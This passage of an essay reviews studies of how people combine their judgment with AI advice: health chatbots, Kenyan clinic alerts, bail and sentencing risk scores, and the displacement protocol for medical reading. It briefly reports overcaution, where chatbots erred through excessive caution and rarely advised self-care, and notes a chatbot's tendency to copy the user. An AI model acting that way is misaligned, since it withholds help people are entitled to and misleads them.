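In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a doctor from the research team writes that chatbots often mentioned the relevant condition, but participants did not always notice or remember it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed an average of 1.33. Listing fewer conditions lowers the score, because participants got credit for naming any relevant condition. But they also seem to have chosen poorly. About a third of the conditions they listed were correct, roughly what they would have achieved by picking from the model's suggestions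 at random.

These averages allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy was lost at each stage. Multiplying 2.21 by 0.34 gives 0.75 correct suggestions per conversation, so at most 75% of conversations contained a correct suggestion, and fewer did if some contained more than one. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. At least 20 percentage points were therefore lost before the person had a correct suggestion to accept, and up to about 40 were lost afterwards.

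### Simulated patients and newer models

Developers often test chatbots with a second language model that plays the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The Oxford researchers also tried this, and the simulated patients did better than the real participants and behaved differently. A company that relied on them would have overestimated how much its chatbot would help.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) ran the same experiment with people and with GPT-4o simulating them. GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and introduced some of its own, so the two versions led to different findings. The paper presents this as a warning about experimental design and does not reject simulation altogether.

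Real participants are an imperfect guide too, because they were acting out an illness from a written description. A person in real pain knows where it hurts without checking a description, but might be too frightened to describe it well. The researchers also used the models through a programming interface, without the standing instructions that a commercial chatbot usually has, and tested no reasoning models. All three models are now old, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

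The closest repeat with newer models is a Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, which ran from April to July 2025. Its registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), lists no results. Each person read one of 48 cases, answered alone, then used either a search engine or a DeepSeek model (V3 or R1) and answered again. Recording the first answer improves on the Oxford design because it shows whether people changed a right answer to a wrong one after using the tool. However, the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes with a search engine or under six minutes with DeepSeek. This could favour the chatbot, because it may have removed more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group.

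Other studies tested newer models without users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* gave 45 written cases to 16 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Many of the errors came from excessive caution. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that only a few models, including GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment at home.

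*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated ChatGPT Health, the consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, which is the more dangerous kind of triage error. These results do not show whether people now get more out of a chatbot than the Oxford participants did, but they suggest that better communication alone would not be enough, at least for deciding where to seek care.

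### When the AI asks the questions

Doctors ask about symptoms rather than expecting patients to know which ones matter. Andrew Bean, who led the trial, argues that chatbots should do the same. OpenAI told the New York Times in March 2026 that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks for missing context before it gives a full answer. Across four studies with 163 participants, people valued these questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. In a randomised comparison, participants did not know which system they were using, and they rated Wayfinding AI more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot.

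But these are ratings, and earlier experiments found that people can prefer the display that serves them worse. The participants also asked about their own health, so a researcher can't easily check whether they ended up with the right diagnosis.

The Oxford figures suggest that such questions would not be enough on their own. If 75% of the conversations contained a correct condition and 34.5% of people named one, people took up a correct suggestion about 46% of the time. If a chatbot asked about everything relevant and so recovered its 95% accuracy, about 44% of people would name a relevant condition at the same rate of uptake, still slightly below the control group's 47%. The chatbot would also have to make its conclusion harder to miss, for instance by ending with one clear recommendation and the reason for it.

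An AI that already has all the facts can also ask a question to make the person think. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 210 people who judged whether short statements were logically sound. Given an invented statement such as "Anna ate at the new café and fell ill, so its food is unsafe," an AI giving an ordinary explanation would call the argument invalid because one illness doesn't establish the cause. A questioning AI would instead ask, "If one customer fell ill after a meal, does it follow that the meal was the cause?" People who saw questions spotted flawed logic more accurately than either those who saw the AI's verdict and explanation or those who had no feedback. They were also more inclined to check the information elsewhere.

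The method resembles Miller's imaginary adviser Prudence, who asks what you propose before commenting on it. It suits logic because the reader has everything needed to answer the question. But someone who has never heard of gallstones can't reason their way to that diagnosis, however well the AI phrases its questions. The AI also asks about the flaw it believes it has found, so if it is wrong, the question could make the reader doubt a sound argument. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, recommends the technique but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and should be tested with a designer's own users.

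### Quiz teams with several AIs

The Oxford participants each had one chatbot and no way to learn how good it was. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who, by contrast, could watch several AIs succeed and fail over two tournaments. The players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16 before each round. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents had nicknames and no published record.

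The buzzer questions, which made up half of the game, were about delegation. An AI could answer for its team without anyone checking its answer first. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong answer given too early cost five and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat, one AI buzzed and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it.

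By the researchers' estimate, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone with perfect foresight. They usually acted late, after the AI had already lost them points: 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal and 18% came earlier. (The paper also puts the average decision 3.4 questions too early. That can't be right if only 18% were early, by 9.8 questions on average.)

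A team that didn't trust an AI to decide when to answer could mute it and still use its suggestions in the other half of the game. In that half, the people agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with its confidence and explanation, and then settled on a final one.

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| The people's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
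| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams even beat a perfect choice between their two AIs, partly because they sometimes worked out a right answer when neither they nor the AIs had started with one. The conditions favoured this apparently strong complementarity. The question writers set out to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI. The best agents scored about 80% on the question set, so always following one of them might have done almost as well. The people also had a second chance to discuss each question, and no group had a second chance without AI.

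When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right. One researcher watched recordings and noted why teams revised their answers. Decisions based on agreement between the AIs were always right in this sample. Those based on confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, close to chance, because one agent's 90% meant something different from another's.

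Agreement could also mislead teams. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. Teams erred more often when one AI repeated their mistake and the other was correct, failing to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A patient who suggests a wrong diagnosis to two chatbots could likewise reject a correct answer from one because the other agrees with the suggestion, especially if one of them tends to copy the user.

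Practice seems to have helped. When the AIs disagreed, teams' success rate at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. They could learn because they heard the correct answer within a minute or so, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never find out whether its advice was good.

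## Advice that can be rejected: alerts in Kenyan clinics and risk scores for judges

Like the quiz teams, clinicians and judges can usually ignore AI advice, but they may never find out whether they were right to. Laboratory studies have mostly focused on people who follow wrong advice. In working clinics and courts, people also reject much of the advice they get, and a protocol's success depends on how well they choose what to reject.

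### A language model that reads the notes

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda added a language model called AI Consult to its electronic records. To use it, clinicians had to click a button and choose the kind of feedback they wanted. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Any protocol that relies on the person to ask for advice has this weakness, because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask.

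The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without a request. Each time a clinician completes an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
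|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the message |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the record or leave it as it is. A change triggers a new check. The clinician makes every final decision.

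Small details affected whether clinicians used the advice. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because clinicians otherwise waited in case an alert appeared. It also relaxed the rules for red alerts about missing medical history because these had appeared too often.

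### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

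| Type of error | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Even with the tool, the raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits. But when two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

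The raters also saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study its users' notes had a median length of about 600 characters, versus 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially in medical history, may therefore reflect clinicians recording things they already did. Fuller notes are a less plausible explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions.

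Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Their reports may also be a poor measure of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

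### What active promotion changed

During the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one final check was still red. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the alerts.

Penda's managers then promoted the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached others and showed them real cases in which an alert had improved care. Clinicians also received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. In the first month, the tool had reduced diagnostic errors by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but both reductions could have been due to chance. In the main period, the reductions were 16% and 13%.

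Promotion probably explains only part of the improvement. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds and fixed a fault that had delayed the model's responses, sometimes until the advice was no longer useful. Making the left-in-red rate a target also gave clinicians a reason to word their notes so that the alert would clear. But the independent ratings also showed fewer errors, which suggests that clinicians did more than change their wording.

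Clinicians with the tool also appear to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the group without it stayed between 45% and 50%.

### The randomised trial that followed

A separate trial began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

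Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it.

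The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest reduction. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if their treatment was imperfect, so preventing many errors in the records might prevent few failures. Some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from AI Consult, because the earlier version had been available in all 16 clinics. Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool and attributed no serious harm to it.

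The trial also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if every case of full compliance had been unjustified, at least 65% of the partial and complete rejections would have been too, so under-reliance was widespread. Nobody rewarded clinicians for using the tool in this trial, so its results may be closer to what a clinic would get by just switching it on.

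### Why doctors dismiss alerts

Hospital software has warned doctors about drug interactions and allergies for decades. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after seeing too many. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists alert fatigue, lack of trust and disrupted work among the reasons AI tools have struggled in emergency and intensive care.

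Dismissing alerts can be a reasonable habit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and a program flags 18 of those and 98 of the safe ones. A doctor who dismisses all 116 alerts unread is right 84% of the time but lets through the 18 dangerous prescriptions it flagged. A stricter program might flag only 14 dangerous prescriptions and 20 safe ones. It would prevent fewer errors if doctors read every alert, but if they acted on 60% of its correct warnings, compared with 30% for the first program, it would stop about eight dangerous prescriptions instead of five. Penda's yellow bell is meant to avoid this trade-off by offering less urgent advice without interrupting. The same problem arises with the safety-net alerts in breast screening, described later.

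False alarms can't be the main reason for the rejections at Penda, because most of the red alerts were sound. Some clinicians did complain about advice that ignored local guidelines or suggested drugs they could not get. One said the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

Doctors may also stop consulting a tool they consider useful if opening it takes effort. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The four-week trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a hospital emergency department, only one of which had the system. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% during the trial, and patients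 stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 36% chance after four hours and a 13% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the same pattern could arise if the department fills up during the day or if doctors spend their later hours on patients they have already assessed. Doctors were more likely to open the system when they were consulting radiologists, so they had not simply given up on it.

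### A risk score at the bail hearing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the person can go home before trial. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge could release a person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail.

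The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge saw the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
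|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed when it was a signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Judge agreed when it was cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Judge agreed, all cases | 70% | 76% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The recommendation influenced some decisions but left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged. Even when shown a recommendation for cash bail, the judge rejected it nearly half the time.

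Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate, counting both unnecessary cash bail and signature bonds for people who then missed court or committed a crime. Always following the recommendation would have resulted in more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information about each person, was also harsher than the judge. The judge's freedom to reject advice therefore prevented errors, whereas most rejections at Penda were mistakes.

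The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should see the score. They found a benefit only for people rated high on all three risks. Showing the score only in those cases would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. These results come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as a demonstration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

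### Measuring decisions when the outcome never happens

In a laboratory, the researcher knows the right answer to every question, but when a judge jails someone before trial, no one can learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Because of it, researchers can't calculate the agreement and recovery rates directly, and simple comparisons can mislead. For example, a judge who released only the ten safest people in the county would have an excellent record, no matter how many harmless people stayed in jail.

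Some people in Dane County paid their cash bail and went home, but even for them, nobody could observe how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, of whom 800 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond:

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Can researchers observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no trouble | 600 | 620 | Yes |
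| Signature bond, trouble | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Cash bail, would have been no trouble | 200 | 180 | No |
| Cash bail, would have been trouble | 100 | 120 | No |

The researchers don't know that 800 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both groups. So 20 more trouble-free releases must mean 20 fewer unnecessary demands for bail. The researchers can also see that 20 fewer people got into trouble after release. The score therefore prevented 40 errors, whether the unknown number is 750, 800 or 900.

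This calculation assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, which would be false if judges told people their scores and this changed how they behaved. The calculation also can't give an exact error rate for following the score alone, because the judge sometimes demanded bail when the score recommended a signature bond, and we don't know what would have happened in those cases with a signature bond. The researchers could only calculate a range. For unnecessary bail, even the most favourable end of that range was worse than the judge's record.

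### How Virginia's judges departed from the score

A tool can also fail to achieve its purpose because judges have other aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent crimes, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison.

To find out whether the recommendations influenced judges, the economists compared people just above and just below the cutoff, who had almost the same risk but received different recommendations. Those who just qualified for leniency were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of all people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one.

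Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, but overall incarceration for nonviolent crimes did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

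Age explains much of the gap between what the tool recommended and what judges did. Young people reoffend more often, so they receive high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the scores were introduced, the probability of incarceration rose by four percentage points for young defendants compared with older ones. Simulations suggest that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had fully followed the tool's recommendations.

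Whether this leniency was a mistake depends on what a sentence is for. If the only aim is to prevent crime by locking up the people most likely to reoffend, judges were rejecting useful advice. If a 19-year-old also deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, the score left out something the judge was right to consider. The formula for team accuracy can't settle this, because it can only be applied once people agree on the right answer.

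Racial disparities did not measurably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where the scores appeared to influence judges most. This was partly because judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

These results help explain why risk scores have achieved less than forecast. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and others in which letting an algorithm decide who stayed in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, but in practice judges kept the final say. In an earlier brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stressed that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider literature, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest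 effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Effort, reasons and blame

After Penda's redesign, clinicians no longer had to ask for advice, but they could still reject it easily. They could dismiss a red alert by acknowledging it. A hospital or court could make rejection harder by requiring a written reason, but none of these studies tested this.

The effect of requiring people to give a reason when they reject advice would probably depend on the quality of the advice. Suppose people reject 40% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones in a series of yes-or-no decisions, and requiring a reason halves both rates. If 92% of recommendations are correct, then in 100 decisions people keep about 18 more correct recommendations and accept about two more wrong ones. If only half are correct, they keep ten more correct ones and accept 15 more wrong ones. The gains and losses are equal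 when 60% are correct. The rule might therefore have helped at Penda and done harm in Dane County. Written reasons could also reveal recurring faults, such as the unnecessary alerts about injections.

Blame can matter more than effort. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have. A low score can protect a judge who releases someone, because the judge can point to it if that person reoffends. This might explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia became shorter on average, even though the state used their scores only to permit longer sentences for people at high risk. The economists suggested this explanation but did not test it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study described a similar pressure.

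In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) directly tested how dividing responsibility affects diagnosis. They analysed data from 96 licensed doctors in China, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise any diagnosis that differed from the AI's. Three groups read a statement about how the doctor and the AI's developers would share responsibility, and a prompt repeated the message during each case. In the "dynamic" group, reminders of accountability appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

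| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the group with no statement (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, perhaps because doctors assume this anyway. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .07). It did leave doctors' confidence much further from their accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that people take less care when they share responsibility, but they did not measure how responsible the doctors felt.

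The groups' initial diagnoses were about equally accurate. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups then revised their answers more often than those with no statement, but the equal group ended up with the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group with the highest. The results don't include how often GPT-5.2 was right, so readers can't tell whether the dynamic group was better at recognising good advice or at resisting bad advice.

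The dynamic protocol also changed both the allocation of responsibility and the timing of the reminder. A prompt to check again whenever the doctor and AI disagree might work just as well without mentioning responsibility. The experiment had 24 doctors per group and no real patients or lawsuits, so it justifies a larger trial but not yet a change to liability rules. In a busy hospital, doctors might also come to ignore the reminders, as they do other alerts.

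### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes certain AI used in courts and medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as certain court systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

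Being allowed to override AI recommendations does not ensure that people override the right ones. Penda's clinicians and the judge in Dane County could all reject any advice, with very different results. To find out whether oversight works, a hospital or court would have to record what the AI recommended, what the person decided and, where possible, what happened next.

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support describes which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, a program must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the program. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version about programs that give a single recommendation.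 The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against these programs if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other conditions.

Being able to review a recommendation helps only if clinicians have time to do it. In Penda's first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, a difference Korom and colleagues attribute to clinicians responding to the tool's feedback. A busy clinic may not have three extra minutes per patient. In the later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

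## Combining two people and an AI: five protocols in four medical studies

Clinicians need time to assess an AI's advice, and they may accept or reject it for poor reasons. A hospital can avoid both problems by using the AI without showing its advice to anyone. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compares one such protocol, called *displacement*, with four others.

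| Protocol | Name in the paper | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Foreclosure | One doctor answers alone |
| AI alone | Replacement | The AI's answer stands |
| Advice with the case | Traditional | The doctor sees the case and the AI's answer together |
| Advice after a first answer | Inhibition | The doctor answers, sees the AI's answer, then answers again |
| Displacement | Displacement | The doctor answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the two agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, another doctor also answers alone, and the majority wins |

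When the first doctor and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the second doctor has to agree with one of them, so the second doctor's answer always settles the dispute.

### The displacement formula

Let *H* be the average accuracy of the doctors and *A* the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first doctor and the AI are both right: *H* × *A*.
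- The first doctor is wrong, the AI is right, and the second doctor is right: (1 − *H*) × *A* × *H*.
- The first doctor is right, the AI is wrong, and the second doctor is right: *H* × (1 − *A*) × *H*.

Adding these gives

accuracy = *H* × *A* + (1 − *H*) × *A* × *H* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × *H*.

In the knee-scan study, doctors were right 76% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, so the formula gives 0.6080 + 0.1459 + 0.1155 = 0.8694, or about 87%. That leaves about 131 errors in 1,000 scans. In 48 of these errors, the first doctor and the AI would make the same mistake, and no one would review the scan again.

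### Results from the four studies

In the knee study, 14 radiologists judged whether each of 240 MRI scans was normal. In the other three studies, 44 medical professionals classified 20 heart tracings (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 18 X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos of the digestive tract.

| Protocol | Knee scans | Heart tracings | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
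|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice with the case | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Advice after a first answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement scored highest in three of the four studies, but no doctors worked that way. A program repeatedly picked a random case and a random doctor's unaided answer to it. If that answer differed from the AI's, the program used another doctor's unaided answer to the same case. In a real hospital, the second doctor would know that every case they received was disputed, and might read it differently.

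Two of the three wins came in studies that did not test showing advice with the case. The knee study did test this, and displacement led by three points. Cabitza and colleagues call that lead significant, but their margin of error for displacement depends on how many times they ran the simulation. More runs would shrink the margin even with the same 14 radiologists.

Showing the AI's advice immediately worked better than showing it after an initial answer in both studies that compared the two. In the knee study, doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the advice scored 77% with its help, only one point above their unaided accuracy. However, each order was tested on a different set of 120 scans, so one set may have been easier.

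### How much of the gain comes from the AI

Replacing the AI with a third doctor would work almost as well. If three doctors are each right with probability *H* and make independent errors, their majority is right with probability 3*H*² − 2*H*³. When *H* is 76%, the majority is right 85.5% of the time, 1.4 points below displacement. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from having three votes rather than from using an AI.

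The AI's larger contribution is to save work. In the knee study, it agreed with the doctor on 68% of scans, so displacement would need an average of 1.32 human readings per scan. Two doctors who called in a third only when they disagreed would need about 2.36. But displacement still takes about a third more readings than showing one doctor the AI's advice, the protocol it beats by three points.

All these calculations assume independent errors, which is unlikely if some scans are hard for everyone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scans are hard, and doctors are right on 90% of the easy scans and 20% of the hard ones, while the AI is right on 90% and 40%. Their overall accuracies are still 76% and 80%, but displacement now gets only about 811 scans right, which is 11 more than the AI alone, compared with 69 more if errors are independent.

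In the knee study, the formula's prediction matched the simulated result, possibly because the AI was also simulated. If the researchers chose its errors without regard to which scans doctors found difficult, those errors would be more independent of the doctors' errors than a real AI's would be. For endoscopy, the formula predicts about 88%, which is three points too high. Doctors and the AI agreed more often in that study than they would have if their errors were independent.

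### The formulas for advice that doctors see

Cabitza and colleagues also offer formulas for the two protocols in which doctors see the advice. These add a third quantity, *R*, for *appropriate reliance*: roughly, how often doctors are right to follow or reject the AI. For advice with the case, predicted accuracy is whichever is larger, *R* or *A*. For advice after a first answer, it is

*H* × *A* + [*H* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *H*) × *A*] × *R*.

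The first term covers cases that the doctor and the AI both get right from the start. The part in square brackets is the share of cases where they disagree.

The paper reports that its method picked the best protocol in every study and predicted that protocol's accuracy to within five points. Putting the published averages into all the formulas gives a less favourable picture:

| Study | Displacement: predicted / observed | Advice after a first answer: predicted / observed | Advice with the case: predicted / observed |
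|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 87% / 87% | 70% / 77% | 80% / 84% |
| Heart tracings | 64% / 63% | 78% / 66% | 84% / 82% |
| Spine X-rays | 88% / 89% | 77% / 88% | – |
| Endoscopy | 88% / 85% | 80% / 80% | – |

The formula for delayed advice is off by 7 to 12 points in three of the four studies. One likely cause is that it uses *R* as the share of disagreements that doctors resolve correctly, whereas the paper's definition of *R* also counts some cases where the doctor and the AI agreed.

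The formula for advice with the case has a more basic flaw. It can never predict that a doctor with AI will do worse than the AI alone, although this usually happens when the AI outperforms the doctor. A hospital could use the displacement formula for a first estimate, but it should test the other protocols directly.

### Why heart tracings gave the opposite result

The people who read the heart tracings were right 54% of the time without help. If their errors were independent of the AI's and there were only two possible answers, the AI would be right in about two-thirds of its disagreements with them. But under displacement, a second person who is also right 54% of the time settles those disagreements, so the group scores below the AI.

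Rearranging the formula shows when this happens. Displacement beats the AI alone only if

*A* < *H*² ÷ [*H*² + (1 − *H*)²].

For people who are right 54% of the time, the limit is an AI accuracy of 58%, but the AI in the study scored 70%. The limit is 91% for doctors who are right 76% of the time and 97% for those who are right 85% of the time. *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, an earlier study of double reading, concluded that good protocols easily surpass even a realistic "super-human" AI. By this formula, that holds only until the AI is much better than the people.

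By the same formula, a weak AI can help good doctors. If doctors are right 85% of the time, an AI that is right 70% of the time would raise the group's accuracy to 90%, because it mainly picks out cases for another look.

People who saw the advice with the tracing scored 82%, so they corrected at least 40% of the AI's errors. This result is harder to explain. Cabitza and colleagues point out that this study included more people with relatively little expertise. Such people may find it easier to check a suggested diagnosis than to think of one, and committing to a wrong answer first may make them less willing to change it. But a separate group used each order, and the 54% baseline comes only from the group that answered first. The group that saw the advice immediately may already have been more skilled.

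### Combining confidence instead of counting votes

A majority vote doesn't account for how sure each voter is. A weighted average does, but the result can never be more certain than the most confident voter's estimate. Suppose half of all patients with a certain shadow have cancer. For one such patient, a doctor estimates the risk at 80% and the AI estimates it at 70%. With the weights from the opening example, 0.7 for the AI and 0.3 for the doctor, the average is 73%. If the doctor and the AI relied on independent evidence, the real risk is higher than either estimate, because each has found a separate reason to suspect cancer.

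Bayes' rule gives the right answer in that case. It uses odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer:

combined odds = doctor's odds × AI's odds ÷ starting odds.

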